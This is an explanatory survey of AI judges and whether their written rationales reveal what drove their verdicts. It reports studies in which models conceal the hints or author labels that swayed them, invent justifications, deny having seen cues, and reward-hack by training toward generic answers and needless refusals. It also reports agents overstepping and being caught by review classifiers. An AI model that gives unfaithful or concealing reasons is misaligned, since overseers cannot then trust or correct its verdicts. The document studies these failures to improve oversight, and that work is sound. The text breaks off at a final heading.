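# Written reasons as a check on AI judges: whether they are faithful, correct and able to reveal errors

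## AI judges and the reasons they give

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates the work of another AI system or, less often, of a person. It receives the work and instructions for assessing it, then returns a verdict, which may be a score, a preference between two answers, or a finding that an action breaks a rule. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", after large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers adopted it because human evaluation is slow and expensive. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the overlap in wording between an answer and a reference text, also track human opinion poorly on complex or creative work, as Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) note in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*.

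Most AI judges can also explain a verdict in ordinary sentences, and this written explanation is called a rationale. If a judge is right nine times in ten, someone still has to find the verdicts that are wrong, and the rationale seems a natural place to start. How much it helps depends on how the judge produces the text and what its training rewarded.

### From prompt to verdict

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) describe an AI judge as a function. It takes one item, a pair or a longer list, along with criteria and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a result, which may include an explanation and suggestions for improvement. In practice, the function is a prompt made up of instructions and the material to be judged. In a typical prompt, from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), researchers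 instruct the model to act as an impartial judge of a response and to consider its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The prompt includes no rule for weighing accuracy against creativity, so the weighting is left to the model.

A rubric removes some of that freedom by splitting the assessment into separate criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting score as

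$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k,x,y)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the response, $c_k$ one of the $K$ criteria, $s$ the score on that criterion and $w_k$ its weight. Take an invented rubric for advice after a blow to the head: 5 points for listing the danger signs, 3 for explaining when to go to hospital, 2 for plain language. A response that meets only the criteria on danger signs and hospital gets 8 out of 10. The judge then answers a series of narrow questions. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), where a judge grades research reports, each call contains one question, one report and one criterion, and the judge returns a whole number from 0 to 4. It returns nothing else, so there is no rationale to inspect.

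Judges can also compare responses. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both kinds of judge. One sees a single response and returns a label and a short reason. The other sees two responses to the same query, scores each from 0 to 10, marks which is better or whether they are similar, and gives a reason. Comparing responses makes the exact meaning of a score like 7 less important, but the judge can still pick a winner when both responses are bad.

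### What a wrong verdict costs

AI judges score models' answers on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, contains 48,562 rubric criteria, and a model checks whether each response meets them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agree with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Wrong verdicts misinform people who rely on the rankings. Systematic errors remain even when scattered ones partly cancel over thousands of criteria. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), reordering the options in a rubric changed which candidate ranked first for 15% to 41% of prompts.

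Judges also supply the reward in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their preferences. The model in training then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The trained model therefore learns to produce more of whatever the judge overrates, which researchers call reward hacking. *Multimodal Reward Hacking* lists symptoms that include generic answers that ignore the query, needless refusals and a collapse into one short refusal template.

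In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the model writes 16 responses to every prompt. Comparing all pairs would take 120 judgments, so the developers arrange the responses in a circle and compare each with the next, which takes 16. Each response appears in two comparisons, once as the first response and once as the second, and its basic reward is the average of its two scores. For the later *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trained a judge to follow written principles, so that developers could steer the model on matters such as safety. The judge in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) compares every response with one fixed reference instead of with a neighbour.

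The third use is to police agents, which are models that run commands or edit files on a computer. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, and a separate model reviews its requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions. Of these, 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. Each refusal comes with a rationale, which helped the agent find a safer route in four cases. In the other three, the agent stopped to ask the user.

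A missed violation can do serious damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which the company's classifier stopped an agent that was about to tear down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs. In Trębacz and colleagues' tests, the reviewer correctly refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped, so it let roughly one in ten through. To reduce false alarms, OpenAI accepted that its code-review agent would catch somewhat fewer faults, reasoning that people bypass a checker that raises too many false alarms.

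### Judges that write and judges that do not

The plainest reward model writes nothing. *GRAM-R²* (2025) describes the usual design: a language model without its final word-predicting step, which gives each response a single number. Developers train it on pairs with a known winner, using the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that response A beats response B is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

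A gap of 2 between the numbers means an 88% chance that A wins. Someone who doubts the number has nothing to read.

Other judges give the verdict first and then explain it. A language model produces text piece by piece, with each piece depending on what comes before, so an explanation written after the verdict cannot have influenced it. The explanation may still accurately describe what did, but the order of writing does not ensure this.

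A generative reward model reverses the order. It writes a rationale first and then a preference based on both the rationale and the original material, so the written reasons can at least affect the verdict. Developers use that preference as the reward in training another model. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) points out that writing a rationale takes much more computation than giving only a number.

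An AI judge can be trained to give reasons without being rewarded for their quality. NVIDIA's judge for Nemotron 3 Nano discusses the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, rates each for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and then gives a ranking from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is). In training, its reward was the negative of the total distance between its three numbers and the reference numbers, with a further penalty of 10 for breaking the output format. If the reference ratings are 5 and 2 with a ranking of 1, and the judge gives 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, its reward is −2 whether its discussion is careful or nonsensical.

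According to *R-Align* (2026), developers still commonly train and test generative reward models on the final preference and ignore the quality of the reasoning. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* that a judge rewarded only for its final preference can pick the winner by length or style and then fill in supporting judgments, even though those judgments appear before the verdict in the text.

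Reasoning models generate a long working text before they answer, and users often see little or none of it. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had language models judge the individual steps of agents. They asked each judge for a concise critique that a person could digest, separate from any internal reasoning, and then for a yes-or-no verdict. The judge may already have reached its verdict in its internal reasoning, in which case the critique is closer to an explanation after the fact, even though it comes before the verdict. A reader who sees only the critique cannot tell whether this happened.

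### Known biases

The best-known biases of AI judges are favouring responses in a particular position (such as first), longer responses, and text from the judge's own model. Position bias had almost disappeared in the five 2026 language-model judges tested in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), but all five still showed a length bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a negligible length bias in 21 judges, with the caveat that the result comes from one rubric and one way of measuring length, so the two findings need not conflict. Self-preference persists. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge favoured its own model, ranking its own answer an average of 1.22 places closer to first than the other judges did.

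### What people hope to get from reasons

When an AI judge gives only a score, readers can't detect bias from any single case. A rationale might expose it, and reading one should be quicker than judging the case afresh. Pisupati and colleagues cite a figure of about two hours for a person to annotate one agent's run on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. In their own study, people needed about 20 minutes to assess a judge's critiques of a customer-service run and 30 minutes for a data-science run. The tasks differ, so these figures are not a clean measure of the time saved. The reviewers also saw only runs in which a judge had flagged something, so they never saw runs in which every judge missed the error.

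Having people redo every judgment works badly even where it is officially required. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. In its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, compared with 89% for the automatic classifier. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Yet users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Plans differ from rationales, and people may reject them for many reasons, but the contrast suggests that people push back more when they have fewer and more substantial things to read. If there are still too many rationales for people to read, a second model, called a meta-judge, can review them instead.

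### Five questions about a rationale

All of this assumes that the rationale is good for something, and there are several ways in which it can be good or bad:

1. Is it faithful? That is, are the stated reasons the ones that decided the verdict?
2. Is it correct? Are the reasons true, and would a competent reader count them?
3. Is it sufficient? Do the reasons, once someone has verified them, establish the verdict?
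4. Is it useful to a checker? Does reading it help someone tell a right verdict from a wrong one?
5. Is it robust to training? Do these qualities survive when developers optimise the judge, or optimise another model against it?

An invented case shows how the answers can differ. A user asks how long the Berlin Wall stood. Response A correctly answers, in one line, that it stood for 28 years, from 1961 to 1989. Response B has four tidy paragraphs on the Cold War but wrongly gives the figure as 38 years, from 1951 to 1989.

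Suppose a question has a one-number answer, and a judge picks response B because, it writes, B is longer and more thorough. If length really did decide the choice, the rationale is faithful, but the reason is a bad one for that question. The rationale still helps the reader, because it shows the flaw in the judge's reasoning.

A judge might have a strong habit of choosing whichever response comes first, in this case A. It picks A and writes that B misdates the building of the wall, which went up in 1961. This statement is true, easy to confirm and a good reason to prefer A, but it played no part in the verdict. If the order is swapped, the same judge picks B, perhaps praising its historical background. Someone who had checked the original rationale would have found nothing wrong with it and would have trusted the judge on the next pair without good grounds.

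Smaller changes to the rationale show how the remaining properties differ. "A correctly states that the wall fell in 1989" is true, but B gives the same date, so the rationale provides no reason to choose A over B. *Judging the Justification* (2026) starts from this kind of gap, where the verdict is correct but lacks a sound justification. "A is more accurate" would be enough to decide the verdict if someone could verify it, but it doesn't give the checker a specific fact to look up, as a rationale citing a date does.

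Robustness to training is a property of the process that produced the judge, so it cannot be seen in any single rationale. Suppose developers notice that good rationales tend to cite a factual error and start rewarding the judge for citing one. This does no harm on the Berlin question, but when both responses are factually correct, the judge can get the same reward by inventing an error.

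## Faithfulness: are the stated reasons the ones that decided the verdict?

A faithful rationale gives the reasons that decided the verdict, whereas a plausible one seems clear and convincing to a reader. In *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025) count both faithfulness and plausibility among the core properties of a good explanation (NLG, or natural language generation, is the automatic writing of text). They point out that researchers usually evaluate AI judges by asking people whether the explanations seem reasonable, which measures plausibility but not faithfulness.

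People's explanations of their own choices can be plausible and wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied that position had mattered.

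### Two links

For a judge that writes its rationale before its verdict, faithfulness involves two causal links. Disclosure is the link from the real cause of the verdict to the rationale, and it holds if the rationale includes that cause. Dependence is the link from the rationale to the verdict, and it holds if changing the stated reasons would change the verdict.

Suppose an AI judge compares two summaries of a court ruling, and the prompt labels summary B as the work of a law professor. The label sways the judge, but the judge writes that B states the ruling more precisely, and then chooses B. When an experimenter edits the written reason to say that A is more precise and lets the judge continue from there, the judge chooses A. The verdict depends on the written reason, but a reader can't tell from that reason that the label led the judge to write it.

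Another judge writes that it prefers B because a law professor wrote it, then chooses B. When the experimenter replaces that sentence with praise for A, the judge still chooses B, because it can see the label in the prompt that attributes B to the professor. The written reason discloses what influenced the verdict, but the verdict doesn't depend on the judge having written it. An auditor would probably prefer this judge, since its rationale at least reveals the problem.

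For a judge that gives its verdict first, only the disclosure link applies.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, split the idea more finely. Their subject is the chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before it answers. They set four conditions:

- Causal relevance: altering a step, for example by negating it, would affect the answer.
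- Causal dependence: the conclusion really comes from the reasoning.
- Completeness: the text covers all the critical causes.
- Soundness: the reasoning follows standards such as logic.

Completeness is close to disclosure, and relevance and dependence together make up the link from text to verdict. Soundness fits less well, as Barez and colleagues partly concede, because a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately. They require a chain of thought to list only the causes that matter, not every internal computation.

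### Planting a hint

Nobody knows in advance what will cause a model's answer, so experimenters often supply a cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option from the one the model chose, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they assume the hint caused the switch and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

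A 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues made the method well known. In one set-up, as Barez and colleagues describe it, the experimenters reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct choice always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, even when it led to wrong answers, and wrote detailed arguments for those answers. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the ordering.

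Those models are old, and newer ones do better. In April 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave hints to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), Claude mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it used one, and R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded the models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often made up justifications and didn't mention the hints.

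Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, also found that models without reasoning training rarely mention a hint. In their tests, R1 mentioned it 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training. Because R1's rate was 39% in one set of tests and 59% in another, neither figure should be treated as a property of the model. *Lie to Me* (2026), another study of reasoning models, cites evidence that faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts cases in which a model did not just omit the hint but wrote that it saw none in the question, while evidently using it, much as the shoppers denied the effect of position.

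A high score on this test would be only partly reassuring because, as Barez and colleagues note, a model may mention the planted hint but omit other important causes, or include steps that had no effect on its verdict.

### The same question in reverse

Planted hints are artificial, and a model's stated reasoning might be more faithful on ordinary questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", filtered so that one answer had to be yes and the other no. They collected ten responses to each question from 15 leading models.

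One pair of questions given to Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, the model reasoned correctly from the hemispheres and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered no. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Either argument would look reasonable to someone who saw only one of them. In other pairs, models gave the same film different release dates depending on how the question was worded.

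The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Answers across the whole group of similar questions had to lean at least 5 points towards yes or no. The version with the lower accuracy also had to be the one whose right answer went against that lean. By this test, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget.

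Rewording a question may make a model recall different facts, in which case the stated facts did lead to the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this, but they could partly detect the models' leaning toward an answer in their internal activity before the reasoning began, which suggests that at least some of the arguments came after the lean. The low rates also don't establish faithfulness, because consistent answers are necessary for it but not sufficient. A judge that always prefers the longer response will give consistent verdicts when the order of the responses is swapped, even if its stated reasons never mention length.

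### Editing the explanation

Hints test whether a model discloses what influenced its answer. To test whether the answer depends on the written reasons, an experimenter can change those reasons and see whether the answer changes to match. Terentowicz and colleagues did this with judges that mark errors in a text. Each judge receives a summary or story and a criterion such as coherence. It lists the faulty passages, explains each fault and rates its severity from 1 to 5, then gives the whole text a score from 1 to 5.

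The experimenters kept the text and the criterion fixed, edited the list of errors, and had the judge regenerate only the final score. They raised or lowered the severity ratings, rewrote the explanations to sound harsher or milder, and added or removed errors. In the most extreme edit, they added a maximum-severity error that covered the entire text, with an explanation that it completely compromised the text's quality. They tested three models, Nemotron 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B, on two collections of summaries and one of stories.

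The scores changed less than they should have if they depended on the listed errors. The all-encompassing error left 56% to 81% of the story scores and 29% to 76% of the summary scores unchanged, depending on the model. In Nemotron's ratings of factual accuracy, removing all but one of the listed errors changed only 32% to 37% of scores, and raising the severity of every error left more than 90% of the top scores unchanged. Some scores even moved in the wrong direction. When the experimenters made every error one point milder, about 10% of the texts with a top score lost it.

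Terentowicz and colleagues conclude that the models respond more to the wording of an explanation than to its severity number. Their figures support this better for milder edits than for harsher ones. In all three collections, when severity rose by two points, Gemma and Qwen changed their scores more often in response to the number than to the wording.

These results don't prove that the judges ignore their reasons, because the judge can see the original text while it rescores. If an experimenter adds a false report of a devastating error to the notes on a good story, a sensible judge might check the story and disregard the note. Low sensitivity to a false reason may therefore be good judgment. Removing mentions of real errors avoids some of this problem, though the judge may notice those errors again for itself. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may also behave erratically because an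 edited text looks unlike anything it would write, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the edited step mattered either. Models also often have several routes to one result. When experimenters deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working for √144, the model still answered 12.

An evaluator can also be designed so that its score depends on its stated reasons. TIGERScore, an earlier evaluator that Terentowicz and colleagues mention as an exception, assigns a penalty to each error and adds the penalties up with a fixed formula, so removing an error must change the total. The drawback is a lower correlation with human ratings. A weighted rubric works similarly, since the total is calculated from the scores on the criteria. In both designs, however, an author label could still influence which errors the model finds or how it scores the criteria.

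### When a hint goes unmentioned

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (ACL, July 2026), Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the conclusions others draw from hint tests. A hint can shape the steps a model writes without being named in them. A written explanation has to compress a large, parallel computation into a few sentences, so a missing hint may show that the explanation is incomplete rather than false.

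One study first reproduced the usual result with three small models and three kinds of hint. At least 80% of the chains of thought that followed a hint did not mention it. The study then ran two other tests on the chains that left the hint out. The first test replaces the whole chain with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. In many settings it changed for more than 20% of these chains, and the highest rate was 60%. The second test trains the model to forget one reasoning step, then asks the question again without any written reasoning. By this measure, at least half of the testable chains from Llama-3.2-3B were faithful. This second test is lenient because it counts a whole chain as faithful if any single step makes a difference to the answer.

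Next they asked whether more attempts would bring the hint into the open. They drew 128 responses to each question and kept the $n$ that followed the hint, of which $c$ mentioned it. The chance that at least one of $k$ of those responses mentions the hint is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over questions. If 2 of 10 responses mention the hint, the chance is 20% for one response and 78% for five. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 90% with 16 responses, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in metadata or conveyed by black squares beside the answers, extra attempts barely helped any of the three. Zaman and Srivastava take the difference as a sign that the professor hint was at work in the silent responses too, and that the model only sometimes put it into words.

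Their most direct evidence comes from mixing and matching questions and chains. Let $x$ be the plain question and $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ and $c_h$ the chains that the model writes for each, and $p_h$ the probability that it gives the hinted answer. Then

$$\text{direct effect}=\mathbb{E}[\,p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)\,]$$

$$\text{indirect effect}=\mathbb{E}[\,p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\,]$$

The direct effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when the hint is added to the question and the original chain is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the question has no hint but the original chain is replaced with the one the model wrote when given the hint. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.10 when given neither the hint nor the hint-influenced chain, 0.25 with only the hint, and 0.45 with only the hint-influenced chain. The direct effect is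 then 0.15 and the indirect effect 0.35, so most of the hint's influence comes through the chain.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains never mentioned the professor. The metadata hint mostly worked directly, which fits the idea that the model took the answer and then wrote a justification. In Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, chains written under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

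These results are good evidence against the view that a chain has no effect on the answer when it doesn't mention the hint. They are less useful to someone who wants to know whether the hint influenced the answer. A chain that argues for B will make B more likely, even if it leaves out the hint that led to the argument. Similarly, the judge who praises the professor's summary for its precision may rely on that reason without disclosing what led to it. Zaman and Srivastava say the hint test is a useful measure of reporting, but object to calling it a measure of overall faithfulness. Barez and colleagues accept that the test can overstate the problem, but regard any notable amount of unfaithfulness as dangerous.

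The objection matters most when deciding what to do with the rest of an AI judge's rationale. If the judge leaves out an author label, the reasons it does give may still have contributed to the verdict, so it would be a mistake to discard them all. But calling the rationale "incomplete" doesn't help an auditor who needs to know whether the label affected the verdict. Developers who ask judges for concise rationales may also get less disclosure. When Chua and Evans collected pairs of responses from the same model, one that mentioned the hint and one that didn't, the one that didn't was shorter in 69% to 82% of pairs.

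The evidence on this side has weaknesses too. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to detect mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. But the findings held when they repeated the three-dots and forgetting tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words. The tests of faithfulness also disagree with one another. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava edited models to produce explanations known to be faithful or unfaithful, then checked which tests could tell them apart. The three-dots type of test did best overall, but performance varied with the task and the model.

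### Predicting what the model will do next

Another approach tests whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's decisions in other cases, without examining what happened inside the model. An explanation that captures how the model decides should make those predictions more accurate. Researchers call this simulatability.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested it on questions about Wikipedia passages. A model answers one question and explains its answer. A predictor, in this case GPT-5-mini, then has to guess how the same model will answer a different question about the same passage. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it, and the value of the explanation is the difference:

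$$\Delta = \text{Score}_{\text{with}} - \text{Score}_{\text{without}}$$

Over 1,204 pairs of questions, explanations that three models wrote after answering raised the share of exactly correct predictions by only 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised it by 18.4 to 24.0 points. Hong and Roth also tried a plain template that quoted the sentence with the most influence on the answer. They found that sentence by altering parts of the passage. The template raised the share by 9.9 to 16.9 points, more than the fluent explanations the models wrote after answering.

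A further experiment complicates this apparent support for judges that reason first. Hong and Roth gave the predictor one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of Llama 3 by 24.0 points, and predictions of the other two models by an average of 18.2. About three quarters of the benefit therefore did not depend on which model produced the reasoning. Reasoning about a passage contains information about the passage, which helps to predict any model that reads it competently.

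The same would happen with judges. A rationale that correctly points out a wrong date helps predict the verdict of almost any decent judge, including one that chose by position. Researchers who use this test on a judge need to compare its rationale with another judge's rationale for the same case. Only the improvement in prediction over that other rationale is evidence of faithfulness.

### Checking "if this had been different"

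Explanations often imply what would have happened if something had been different. If a judge prefers a response because it cites sources, removing the sources should weaken the preference. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated system for testing such claims on unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. The models studied were answering users, not judging.

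The system draws 30 responses to a prompt and looks for odd behaviour that recurs. An investigating model then edits the prompt, draws 30 new responses, and measures how the rate changes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a small function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down, and adds "min". Called with 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but 26 of the 30 responses gave the range as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

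The researchers used such experiments to make claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They labelled a claim true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if by at most 15, and dropped the claims in between. The gap keeps random variation between samples from deciding the label.

Models without special training were poor at judging such claims about themselves. In one test, researchers asked models whether their answer would have been different if the user hadn't stated an opinion. The answer would have changed in half the cases, but Qwen3-8B always said yes and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B always said no, so neither model's responses were informative. Models' open-ended explanations of their own behaviour also didn't help five other models predict the results of the edits.

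Writing out a chain of thought did not guarantee that the stated reasons were the ones that decided the choice. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When the experimenters moved the show to the bottom of the list, the model picked it in 4 of 30. People in the stockings experiment also gave reasons that left out position, though they favoured the item at the other end of the row.

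Training on the results of such experiments improved the models' predictions about themselves but did not reveal any special access to their own workings. Karvonen and colleagues trained a second model on the same data about the first, and it predicted the first model's behaviour equally well. They note that another team found an advantage for self-prediction in a narrower test with hints, so the question remains open. If the advantage is absent or small, a judge's account of why it chose a response deserves no more trust than one from another model trained on the judge's behaviour.

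### Comparing reported weights with real ones

There is more encouraging evidence from a set-up in which the experimenters know how the model decides, because they trained it to decide that way. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 characters who each make one type of choice. Macbeth, for instance, shops for condos. Every option has five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each character has a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The character chooses whichever option has the higher value of

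$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i\,o_i$$

where $o_i$ is the option's normalised value on attribute $i$ and $\omega_i$ the weight. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character without ever showing them the weights. They then estimated from new choices the weights that each model was really using, and separately asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute.

The reported weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense, and the original models' guesses had correlations of only about 0.10 and −0.01. The models also reported the weights in a fresh conversation, so they couldn't have worked them out by looking back at their choices. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to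 about 0.75. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80, much better than the stockings experiment would suggest.

A correlation of 0.54 leaves most of the variation in the weights unexplained. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspect at all, since training on the choices may itself have taught the models to describe them. And they measured what a model can report when asked about a specific attribute. A judge might be able to report that it gives length a lot of weight, yet never mention length in a rationale.

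The method would suit AI judges because many judging prompts leave the weighting of criteria to the model. Developers could use a judge's verdicts to estimate its weights, including the weight it gives to length, and compare them with the weights it reports.

### Looking inside the model

All these tests examine only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers can also trace the internal activity that leads to an answer. In the best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59. When asked how, it describes the method children learn at school, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues summarise a study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the computation and found that the model combined several pathways, including one resembling a lookup table that handles "something near 36 plus something near 60". The school method is correct and gives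 95, so the explanation would satisfy a reader even though it doesn't describe what the model did.

The same researchers traced a case closer to a biased verdict. They gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps leading to 4, one of which used a value of 0.8. The trace showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because it would produce 4. Someone reading only the written steps could have found that the step was wrong, but could not have known that the model had started from the hinted answer.

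Such traces take a lot of work, and quicker tools have not yet been shown to work on everyday behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, three tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable descriptions or features. The predictor had to say which edits would change Gemma's behaviour. Reading only the conversation, it ranked a true claim above a false one about 81% of the time, and none of the tools improved on that. The tools' output often mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor alter the internal activity, because that would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Barez and colleagues add that the more precise methods scale badly to large models, and that interfering with one part of a model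 can have unintended effects elsewhere.

These studies trace models that answer questions, do arithmetic or chat with users. To do the same for a judge, researchers could look for the internal activity that represents an author label, suppress it, and record both the verdict and the rationale. If the verdict changed but the rationale still cited precision, they would have found a cause missing from the rationale. When the label is in the prompt, it is much easier to move it to the other response and ask again, which requires no access to the model's internals.

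## Omission and rationalisation: how a judge's reasons misreport its verdict

A rationale can misreport a verdict through omission, which means leaving out something that swayed the judge. It can also do so through rationalisation, which means giving reasons that fit the verdict, or a label attached to the responses, but did not produce the verdict. The two often occur together, because a judge that doesn't mention what swayed it, such as a law professor's name, still has to give other reasons. Researchers have studied both by changing a label while keeping the responses the same.

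### Swapping the labels

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 pairs of texts from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions with explanations for lay readers, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a test of creative writing. Below each pair, the researchers added a sentence about each text that gave it an invented date or source. For example, they dated the first text to 2025 and the second to 1950, then swapped the labels and asked again. The source labels attributed a text to a human, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source.

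The prompt asked for the number of the better response and then a brief reason, so the experiment tests disclosure and not dependence.

GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72 of 100 pairs when it was labelled 2025 and in 42 when the same answer was labelled 1950. This difference of 30 percentage points is the verdict shift rate. With the labels "expert" and "unknown source", the figures were 62 and 44, a shift of 18 points. The cue acknowledgment rate, the share of rationales that mention the label, was zero for both judges under every label. The judges instead cited clarity, fluency and completeness.

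*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows the results for stories. Each cell gives the shift in percentage points towards the label named first in the heading, followed by the percentage of rationales that mention the label.

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
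|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 8 / 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 1 | 7 / 0 | 19 / 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 / 0 | 45 / 1.5 | 35 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 / 5 | 25 / 0 | 74 / 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 65 / 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 46 / 5.5 |

Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points towards stories labelled 2025 and never mentioned the date. It also shifted by 29 points towards stories labelled as the work of an older author. None of the six judges mentioned age in a rationale for a story.

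Two judges mentioned the date more often on factual answers than on stories. Qwen3-235B mentioned it in 57% of its rationales for factual answers and 5% for stories, and Gemma 3 in 46% and 0%. Their verdicts on factual answers still shifted by 32 and 37 points. Qwen3-235B's mentions of education fell from 76% on factual answers to 13% on stories, where its verdicts shifted by 74 points. A date or a degree may seem a more respectable reason to trust a scientific explanation than to prefer a story. Whatever the cause, a judge that mentions a label on one kind of task can't be relied on to mention it on another.

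Some of these labels could be reasonable evidence. An explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, and a judge that can't check a claim might sensibly give an expert more credit. But the judge should still mention any label it relied on, because if the label is false, a reader who sees only that the chosen answer is "clearer" can't discount it.

The two studies share authors and a design, and GPT-4o's date shifts are identical in both (30 points on answers and 16 on stories). The second study therefore extends the first more than it confirms it.

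### What the two rates measure

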